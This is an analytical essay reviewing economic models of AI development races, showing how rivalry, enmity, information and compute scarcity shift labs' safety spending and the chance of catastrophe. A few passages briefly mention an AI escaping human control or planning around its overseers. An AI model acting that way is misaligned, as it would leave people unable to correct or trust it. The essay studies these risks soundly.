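Capable AI might relieve overshoot, for example by designing better batteries or crops that need less fertiliser. It might also deepen it, since data centres use electricity and cheaper production encourages people to buy more. A formula that Bradshaw and colleagues cite in their reply to Haubrock helps to weigh the two effects:

impact = population × affluence × technology

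Affluence here is consumption per person, and technology is the damage done by each unit of consumption. If AI halves the damage per unit and nothing else changes, total damage halves too. But if AI also triples consumption per person, total damage becomes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times what it was. If consumption per person rose by 10% a year, engineers would have to cut the damage per unit by about 9% a year just to stop total damage from rising.

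They could do much better than that for some kinds of damage. An economy that ran entirely on clean power could grow a great deal without emitting much more carbon, which is the source of all the overshoot in the footprint accounts. Land is harder, because crops, cities and wild animals need space however capable the machines become. The obstacle may also be political rather than technical. Kemp argues that many ways of cutting emissions are already cheap and that powerful interests have blocked them. A better solar panel would not remove that opposition, although one cheap enough might make it unprofitable.

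People who believe that civilisation is close to collapse, and that only advanced AI can save it, have a reason to accept less testing, which could make misalignment more likely. Their reasoning is weak if collapse is decades away, because two more years of safety work would use up little of the time available, while an AI that escaped human control could not be relied on to repair the climate or anything else.

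## How a race for a prize lowers safety

Fear that a rival will finish first may be enough to make a developer cut its testing short, even if it does not fear the collapse of civilisation. Researchers have built mathematical models of this pressure since at least 2013, and in most of them developers who would all prefer a safe outcome still make a disaster more likely. The models differ on whether those developers would slow down if the danger were greater.

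### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Each unit of safety therefore lowers a team's score by one unit, which is a simple form of the safety tax.

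The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. The prize for winning is therefore e, the amount by which a team prefers its own success to a rival's. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

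Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows anyone's capability, even its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that shaves a sliver ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Against that, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

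s = μ / (en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the five teams disliked one another half as much, safety would double to 0.4.

μ measures how widely teams differ in ability. When it is large, skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins, but when it is small, almost any team can win by being careless enough.

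Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones cut safety most, because that is their only hope. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, and a narrow lead makes it reckless. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
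|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of where they stand in the race. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell whether skimping on safety would help, which it couldn't do without knowing its position.

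Openness between rivals sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 67% if each team knows both teams' capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks here and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

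### What rivals know about one another

In that model the highest score wins for certain. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it. They have two states racing for a dangerous military technology, which could be an AI system or a biological weapon. State 1 wins with probability

exp(mk<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(mk<sub>1</sub>) + exp(mk<sub>2</sub>)]

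where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is how decisive a lead is. If one state leads by 0.1, it wins 55% of the time when m = 2 and 88% of the time when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. The effect of openness also depends on decisiveness, m. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they find that they are close. In an example with high enmity, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when m is above about 6. The earlier warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races in which luck hardly matters. In most other races, revealing capabilities lowers the risk.

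A state that doesn't know even its own capability is still the safest, or at least no less safe. But this ignorance is hard to arrange, because a developer can hardly avoid learning what its systems can do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If the true numbers had been public, Washington might have seen less reason to rush. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 shows that revealing a rival's progress can also have the opposite effect. It showed that the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead, which drove the United States to speed up. Both cases fit the model,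 but a few cases chosen as illustrations aren't a test of it.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state's caution partly protects its rival, so each has less reason to be cautious. If nobody knows the capabilities, enmity is at its maximum, and both sides contribute equally to the danger, safety falls by half. The model with two sources of danger looks closer to AI than the original, because several companies run advanced systems at the same time.

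### The price of one more month

These models squeeze the whole race into a single choice of safety level. Gan's model follows it month by month, and safety is lost mostly through haste. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Call a lab's progress between those points F, running from 0 to 1. The hazard at any moment is

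λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a system of capability F in use. The next term is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it grows with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research using 5% of a lab's compute adds about 1.03 to S. This multiplies the hazard at every later level by exp(−1.03), or 0.36, a cut of nearly two-thirds.

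A racing lab reaches the dangerous capability levels before it has learned much. Gan places three-quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of the capability scale. A lab at full speed crosses that half in the last three of its 18 months.

The labs compete for a commercial prize. If lab n arrives in month T<sub>n</sub>, its chance of winning is

p<sub>n</sub> = exp(−κT<sub>n</sub>) / Σ exp(−κT<sub>m</sub>)

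where the sum runs over all the labs. Economists call this a logit contest. The number κ says how much early arrival matters: at zero the prize is a lottery, and at a very high value the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075 a month. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55% of the time instead of a third of the time.

Each lab also has a business that is worth something even if the lab loses the race, but a catastrophe at any lab leaves them all with nothing. Gan uses π for the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain, which is half in the baseline.

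Now suppose that one of N labs considers taking one more month. Let V be the amount by which the industry's cumulative hazard would fall if all the labs took that month. The lab's own systems carry only 1/N of the hazard, so by waiting alone it gains V/N. It loses r, the monthly discount rate, because its rewards come later. It also loses κ(N−1)π/N, because its rivals become likelier to win the prize. It accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives the hurdle:

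V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three labs, r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is 0.5, so the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

If a common rule limits every lab at once, the labs all arrive together and no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The whole reduction in hazard then counts as a benefit to the industry. The only loss left is from discounting, so the hurdle is r, or 0.25% a month, compared with a racing hurdle 33 times as high.

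For example, a month that lowered cumulative hazard by 0.05 would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 73.7%. The three labs would gladly take that month if they decided together, but each would refuse it on its own.

The racing hurdle has three parts. Discounting supplies 0.25 points. The hazard externality, the part of the danger from one lab's speed that falls on the others, supplies 0.5. The contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5. Gan works out what each arrangement would lead to:

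| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Months to the end point | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, but the labs still finish in under six years because compute doubles every six months, giving each almost 3,000 times as much by then. Because of the same growth, modest restraint delays arrival only slightly. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% moves it from 18 months to 22.1 months.

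If governments could bear only a year's delay, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, as the last row of the table shows.

The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs and 10.6% for four, because each extra rival is another lab to win the prize from. These comparisons assume that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard at any given research share. If each new lab brought its own hazard, individual labs might slow down as their number grew, but the total hazard still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

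### One lab's restraint

If only one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. If one lab makes a milder cut, to 5%, the risk is 65%, compared with 40% if all three do.

A promise by all three labs to keep to the slow pace would not last either. At that pace, one more month of delay is worth 0.25% to the industry, but a lab would need 8.3% to keep waiting, so each would gain by quietly speeding up.

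Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company is to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention how fast companies develop AI. In the model, it leaves the racing hurdle unchanged.

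The audits might still reduce the danger by making companies take more care. If every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, but responded by racing harder and put all the rest into capability research, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if the labs did not race harder. The same safety share under a common rule would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

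The model probably overstates the labs' response here. Labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose nothing by abandoning them, whereas a real company would hesitate. Even on Gan's numbers, a cut of 21 points would be a lot for a voluntary accord to achieve. But the accord doesn't require a safety share of 25% or any other level.

In the model, labs would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race, and each lab's research would advance all the others and add to a danger they all share. The labs would settle at the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which restores some of the head start. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model omits.

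### How much of the danger comes from the prize

The share of the danger attributed to the prize depends on the order in which one removes the causes, so one cannot conclude from the 7.5 points in the hurdle that the prize causes nearly all of it.

The chance of catastrophe is 75% under the race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that gap depends on the order of the changes. If the prize first becomes a lottery, the risk falls to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to bear the full cost of the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

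Neither order is right, because each cause makes the other worse. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Removing either cause would remove most of the danger, which helps if a government can remove only one.

### A scenario rather than a forecast

None of these percentages estimates what real companies will do. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then picks the value of κ that makes them choose that share. So the contest's 7.5 points are what remains after subtracting discounting and the externality from the total. If real companies hurry for some other reason, such as impatient investors or disbelief in the danger,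 this method would still count their hurry as an effect of the prize.

These figures are all smaller if the assumed starting risk is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

The method fails altogether if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the externality are then enough to push labs past the assumed 50%. In surveys, AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so a comparable figure should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

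Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Without that progress, labs would have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. I trust the direction of the result, that labs go faster when they decide separately than when they decide together, much more than any of the numbers.

### Whether greater danger deters

One might hope that a terrible enough danger would stop a race by itself. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players are each able to deploy a general AI. Let V be its value, I the cost of deploying it, q the chance that it is safe, S the follower's share of the value and D the harm that a catastrophe does to each player. Then

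leader's payoff = (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower's payoff = SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected harm, (1 − q)D, appears in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out, and leading is better whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)q]

With I = 1, q = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 10, a player prefers to lead once V passes 2. At V = 6, the leader expects 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and the follower expects −5, so the player deploys despite the expected loss because waiting is worse. The expected payoff from deploying is positive only once V passes 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the region stretches from 2 to 102, because players still prefer to lead once V passes 2.

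A player is even more willing to deploy if it fears that its rival is careless. If it thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance, then with D = 10 the threshold drops from 2 to zero. The player would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous one, and a larger D would make it more eager to do so.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research, rises at a constant speed g. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that depends on how far past it the leader is. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with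 its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

The firms may race at top speed forever, or they may pace, which means staying level with the safety threshold once they are both there. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning. Which ones exist depends on the effective hazard, a single number that sums up how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

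- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cut-offs for the hazard are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In one example, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. When the hazard is above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the hazard depends only on the firm in front and there is no danger for some of the time the leader pauses.

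The same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, get a similar result in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and there is a latest time by which the race must end. In one example, that time is 3.5 units of development time, and doubling the hazard lowers it to 1.7. If the firms split the prize evenly whatever they did, they would stop at 1.0, so rivalry over shares accounts for most of the extra development time.

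### Where the two models part

In both accounts a catastrophe hurts everyone, but they differ on what happens when one player holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster, so restraint achieves nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival sees the pause and can respond, and a pause by the leader lowers the hazard whatever the rival does.

Suppose we change the earlier example slightly so that if one player waits, the other takes a little longer to deploy and its system has a 60% chance of being safe instead of 50%. With D = 10, a player who waits now expects −4, so the first player deploys only if V is above 4. With D = 100, V must be above 22. Greater danger deters deployment again because the harm no longer cancels out when the player compares deploying with waiting.

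If the rival would not deploy at all, waiting is worth zero, and the thresholds rise to 12 and 102. This case uses Tan's own formula for a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive.

D cancels out no matter what share of the prize the follower gets, so the winner-takes-all prize isn't the cause of the cancellation. Sharing the prize raises the threshold by making it less attractive to lead. With D = 10, giving the follower about 45% of the prize raises the threshold from 2 to 22, the level at which deployment is worthwhile after counting both players' losses.

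Tan's result fits the last days of a race, when each side believes the other is about to deploy, but it is much less convincing as an account of the years before. Tan accepts part of this, noting that restraint is stable in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the risk of misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the players in that model choose before the race has begun.

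The more hopeful result also has demanding conditions. If firms can hide their capabilities until they release a product, one can build up a lead before the other notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if firms can detect such a lead quickly enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, slow detection can make it rational for both firms to race until disaster strikes.

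The outcome also depends on trust, because every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that the other would never stop. Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help, because a firm that expects to find out soon may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies see themselves as facing a coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh quote a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Such statements are easy to make, and goodwill alone is not enough in the model, because both firms must also know how large the hazard is. A firm that believes the hazard is below the lower cut-off will race however honest its rivals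 are.

### Races in which nothing runs short

These models show that rivalry for position can raise the risk of an AI disaster even when nobody is malicious or irrational. The effect requires a prize worth having, a safety tax, and developers who either bear only part of the harm or expect their rivals to continue regardless. Reducing the prize, sharing it, or holding everyone to the same limit weakens the effect. Its strength outside the models is uncertain because κ and e have to be estimated from evidence.

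The models also cover only part of the path to catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Gan all assume that somebody completes the dangerous technology, so the race can change how safely and how soon it is built, but not whether it is built. The models also include almost nothing that corresponds to catching a faulty system after its release.

Scarcity plays almost no part in these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat capability as something a state already has because of its wealth and military spending. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development costs firms nothing. In Gan's, doubling the world's supply of chips would not change the racing hurdle.

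Only Tan's formula suggests that input prices could have an effect. If more expensive inputs doubled the cost of deployment from 1 to 2, the threshold in the example would double from 2 to 4, and the players would wait longer. But higher chip prices might also crowd out safety research. Comparing the two effects requires a model that includes the price of compute, as Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's 2023 model does.

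## Whether scarce compute and energy raise or lower the danger

A shortage of compute affects safety in two opposite ways. Developers who can buy fewer chips build weaker systems, or build them later, and the delay gives safety researchers more time. But those researchers also need chips, and in a shortage they have to compete for them with customers using current models and colleagues training the next one. In the product B × M × U, scarcity tends to lower B over a fixed period and may raise M.

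### The price of compute in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study rival developers who buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends X<sub>p</sub> on performance and X<sub>s</sub> on safety, it gets

p = bX<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

s = aX<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>p<sup>−θ</sup>

Here p is the performance of the developer's system and s is the odds that the system does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 mean an 80% chance of safety. The exponents β and α set how fast performance and safety, respectively, grow with the compute devoted to each, while a and b are constants. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the safety odds unless the developer devotes more compute to safety.

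Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer loses an amount d if somebody does.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

s = (a / b<sup>θ</sup>) × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × X<sub>p</sub><sup>−θβ</sup>

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety odds therefore change by a factor of c<sup>α − θβ</sup>. When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it, so c is below 1. A number below 1 raised to a negative power is greater than 1, so the odds improve when α − θβ is negative. For identical rivals, then, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ > α/β. A sentence in the paper's introduction appears to reverse this condition, but the equations and numerical results support the version given here.

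Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that performance and safety each grow with the square root of compute, and the dividing line is θ = 1. A developer that halves both inputs loses 29% of its performance. If θ = 2, the weaker system is twice as easy to keep safe, but the loss of safety compute cuts the odds of safety by 29%, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.41 overall. If θ = 0.5, the weaker system is only 19% easier to keep safe, and the same loss of safety compute brings the odds down to 0.84 of what they were. If the odds start at 4, an 80% chance of safety, that chance rises to 85% when θ = 2 and falls to 77% when θ = 0.5.

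This calculation assumes that developers halve both uses of compute when the price doubles. In equilibrium they also choose how to divide what they buy, so they may cut the two uses by different amounts. The paper's equations can be solved for two developers, with d = 0.5 and initial safety odds of 10 each. If the price doubles and θ = 2, each developer cuts performance compute by 38% and safety compute by 53%, and the odds rise only to 11. Weaker systems need less safety work, so the developers cut it more, which removes most of the safety gain. If θ = 0.5, the cuts are 52% and 46%, and the odds fall to 8.9. The chance that at least one of the two causes a disaster falls from 17% to 16% when θ = 2 and rises to 19% when θ = 0.5.

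So the effect runs in the same direction as in the scaling step but is far smaller, at least with these numbers. Jensen and his co-authors solved the model for many combinations of parameters and kept the claims that held in all of them, but they did not prove those claims in general either.

θ is hard to determine. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew, which would favour cheap compute. They also point out that θ could be low or even negative where customers insist on safety, as buyers of self-driving cars do. But a chatbot's harmlessness score is weak evidence about a system that could plan around its overseers. Such a system would probably become harder to test as it became more capable, which would mean a high θ. Nobody has measured θ for systems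 of that kind, so we can't use the condition to determine whether scarce compute raises or lowers the danger.

The model also leaves out time. In it, someone always wins, and more expensive compute lowers the danger only by making the winning system weaker. Any benefit from extra months of safety research would be additional.

### When one developer pays less

Shortages rarely affect all developers equally. One may have a cheap long-term contract while another pays the market price. Jensen and colleagues give OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft's cloud business as an example, and also examine what happens when developers pay different prices.

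A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer uses its cheap compute for safety. A small subsidy can raise the chance of a disaster, because it pays for more performance without ending the race. The result for large subsidies assumes that the developer wants only to win. A developer that also wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake might spend the subsidy on speed even without rivals.

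If either of two developers could cause a disaster, and one is twice as good as the other at turning compute into performance, then which one is safer to support with a moderate subsidy depends on θ. When θ is low, it is safer to help the weaker developer, because helping the stronger one would widen the gap and push the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and it is safer to help the stronger one and relieve the pressure on it. When θ is higher still, it is safest to subsidise neither.

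In the model, giving cheap compute to the more careful developer is often the wrong policy. If being careful means believing that safety is difficult, the policy works reliably only when the rival thinks safety is almost trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If being careful means having more to lose from a disaster, it is often safer to subsidise the less careful developer. With a comfortable lead, that developer spends more on safety, and its careful rival does not cut its own safety spending much in response. If the careful developer gets the subsidy instead, the less careful one spends less on safety to catch up.

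A shortage that drives most competitors out of a race could therefore be safer than a milder one that only changes their order. But it would also leave one company with enormous power, a drawback that is not included in the model.

### More firms and the same chips

When suppliers can't make more chips, a new developer has to get them from existing developers' share. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the industry's total speed and the chance that AGI, once it arrives, causes a catastrophe.

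Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has a fixed 12 units of compute. Two firms with 6 units each might put 2 into speed and 4 into safety. Four firms with 3 units each, and more rivals to beat, might put 1.5 into speed and 1.5 into safety. The industry's total compute for speed would rise from 4 units to 6, and the winner would have put 1.5 units into safety instead of 4.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer firms than this, and when there are more, they expect to lose but race anyway. Unlike a firm that leaves an unprofitable market, a firm that drops out of the race would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

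Giving firms more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can spend more on safety as well as capability, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work. By implication, the effect reverses when many firms compete. A plausible reason is that firms expecting to profit from AGI have more to protect, while firms racing only because others do will spend anything extra on speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

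On this account, a chip shortage would delay AGI whether the industry is crowded or concentrated, but would make it less dangerous on arrival in a crowded industry and more dangerous in a concentrated one. The shortage might also turn a crowded industry into a concentrated one by bankrupting the weaker firms. That would weaken the race, since in Gan's race model the benefit needed to justify a month of delay is smaller with two labs than with three.

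### Who gives up chips for safety

If a company gives its safety researchers more compute, either its customers or its capability researchers get less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks which group it should be. The paper uses the same 18-month scenario as the race model, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, but has a regulator set one lab's shares of compute. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.

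If a lab responds to a compute shortage by cutting the compute that serves customers, it develops its systems on the original dates and customers get less service. Customers keep their share for now if the lab cuts research compute instead, but they wait longer for better models.

Both safety research and service to customers have diminishing returns in Gan's baseline. Half of the lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for instance what it learns by watching systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share spent on it, so the rate of learning is

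y = ½ + ½√(safety share ÷ 5%)

Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% increases the rate by only about 36%. The value customers get also grows with the square root of their compute, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% removes more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5% of its value. Keeping these new shares in place for 18 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

Making the same sacrifice early reduces the risk more. The lab puts more than a third of its compute into safety at first, then reduces the share in steps, reaching the usual 5% halfway up the capability scale. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%. If the chance at full speed were 25% instead, the same approach would lower it to 14%. Early safety research protects at every later stage. Customers also lose less early on, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them then.

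Taking compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each dangerous level of capability. Each unit of compute moved from capability research removes 25% more danger than a unit moved from customers. But customers then wait longer for the finished system and for the chips that capability research would free up when it ended.

Which source is cheaper depends on those released chips. Customers have 45% of the compute at the start, and if they could use at least 63.5% of it after the finish, then delay is expensive for them and they should pay for the extra safety. If they could use less, capability research should pay too. The best rules that Gan found give the following chances of catastrophe:

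| Customers' loss of services | Customers pay for all extra safety | Research may also pay, and customers can use the released chips | Research may also pay, and customers cannot use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

If only a little compute has to be given up, it hardly matters whether it comes from customers or capability research. Taking a large amount from both is far safer than taking it all from customers, because customers value each remaining chip more when they have little compute left.

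The answer also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. If research takes more than 64%, research should give up compute no matter how much customers could use later. Anthropic's share-sale filing suggests that at least one company is above that share. As Gan reads its accounts, compute for paying customers was at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for research, model development, internal use and free users. Because the accounts do not separate out internal use and free users, the research share could be below 64%.

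These conclusions assume that safety research works. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, moving compute to safety from capability research would remove less danger than moving it from customers, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous systems and learn too little to make up for it. If safety researchers learned nothing, moving compute from capability research to safety would increase the danger. A racing lab would also be unlikely to make this transfer on its own, since it wins the prize by arriving first.

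### Chips, electricity and grids in 2026

Compute is already scarce, in that buyers want more than sellers have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capacity has not kept up with demand and that paying customers have run into usage limits and outages. AI companies must often buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, so they risk losing money by buying too much or losing customers by buying too little.

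The supply of AI chips is still growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate it multiplies by 2.5 each year, down from roughly six in 2023.

Electricity use grows much more slowly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres together used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a central projection of 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, with use by AI-focused data centres tripling. The agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 raises the total to 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related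 Investment By 2030* (2026).

Shortages of equipment and grid capacity limit data centre construction more than money does. According to IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), five technology companies now invest more, largely in data centres, than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. Yet the agency's central projection has barely moved since 2025, because builders are waiting for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* adds that the growing number of proposed projects is delaying connections and permits.

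More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. These include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so connecting some of them would ease the shortage. The agency thinks better use of existing grids could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. The November outlook also found that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that developers will not build all of them.

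Local opposition is another limit. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. A developer that loses one site can often build in another county, so these votes will affect where data centres go more than how many there are, unless most counties start voting against them.

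### How much a slower supply would help

Gan's equations can be used to estimate how such limits would change the danger. Gan chose the baseline growth rate, a doubling every six months, as an illustration, and notes that Anthropic's spending on compute grew at about the same pace in the year to mid-2026. The table shows results for slower growth, which Gan does not report but which follow from the model's formulas and baseline values. The last column also assumes that the lab halves its safety share and gives the difference to customers.

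| Lab's compute | Months to the end point | Chance of catastrophe, 5% for safety | Chance of catastrophe, 2.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 | 75% | 82% |
| Doubles every 9 months | 20.7 | 73% | 80% |
| Does not grow | 31.7 | 63% | 75% |

In Gan's race model, scarcity slows the race only slightly. Limiting compute growth to a doubling every nine months, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that world sales are growing, delays the end point by less than three months. Even a complete freeze on compute growth leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% under the common rule, because the lab still spends half of its compute on capability research and its improving models speed up that research.

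If the lab responds to the freeze by halving its safety share, the risk returns to 75%, which cancels the benefit of the freeze. The shortage lowers the risk overall if the lab cuts that share by less than about half, and raises it if the cut is larger.

These figures probably make scarcity look safer than it is. In Gan's baseline, safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety researchers get, not the amount, so they learn as much per month with 5% of a small stock as with 5% of a large one. If they need large experiments on large models, a freeze would slow them too.

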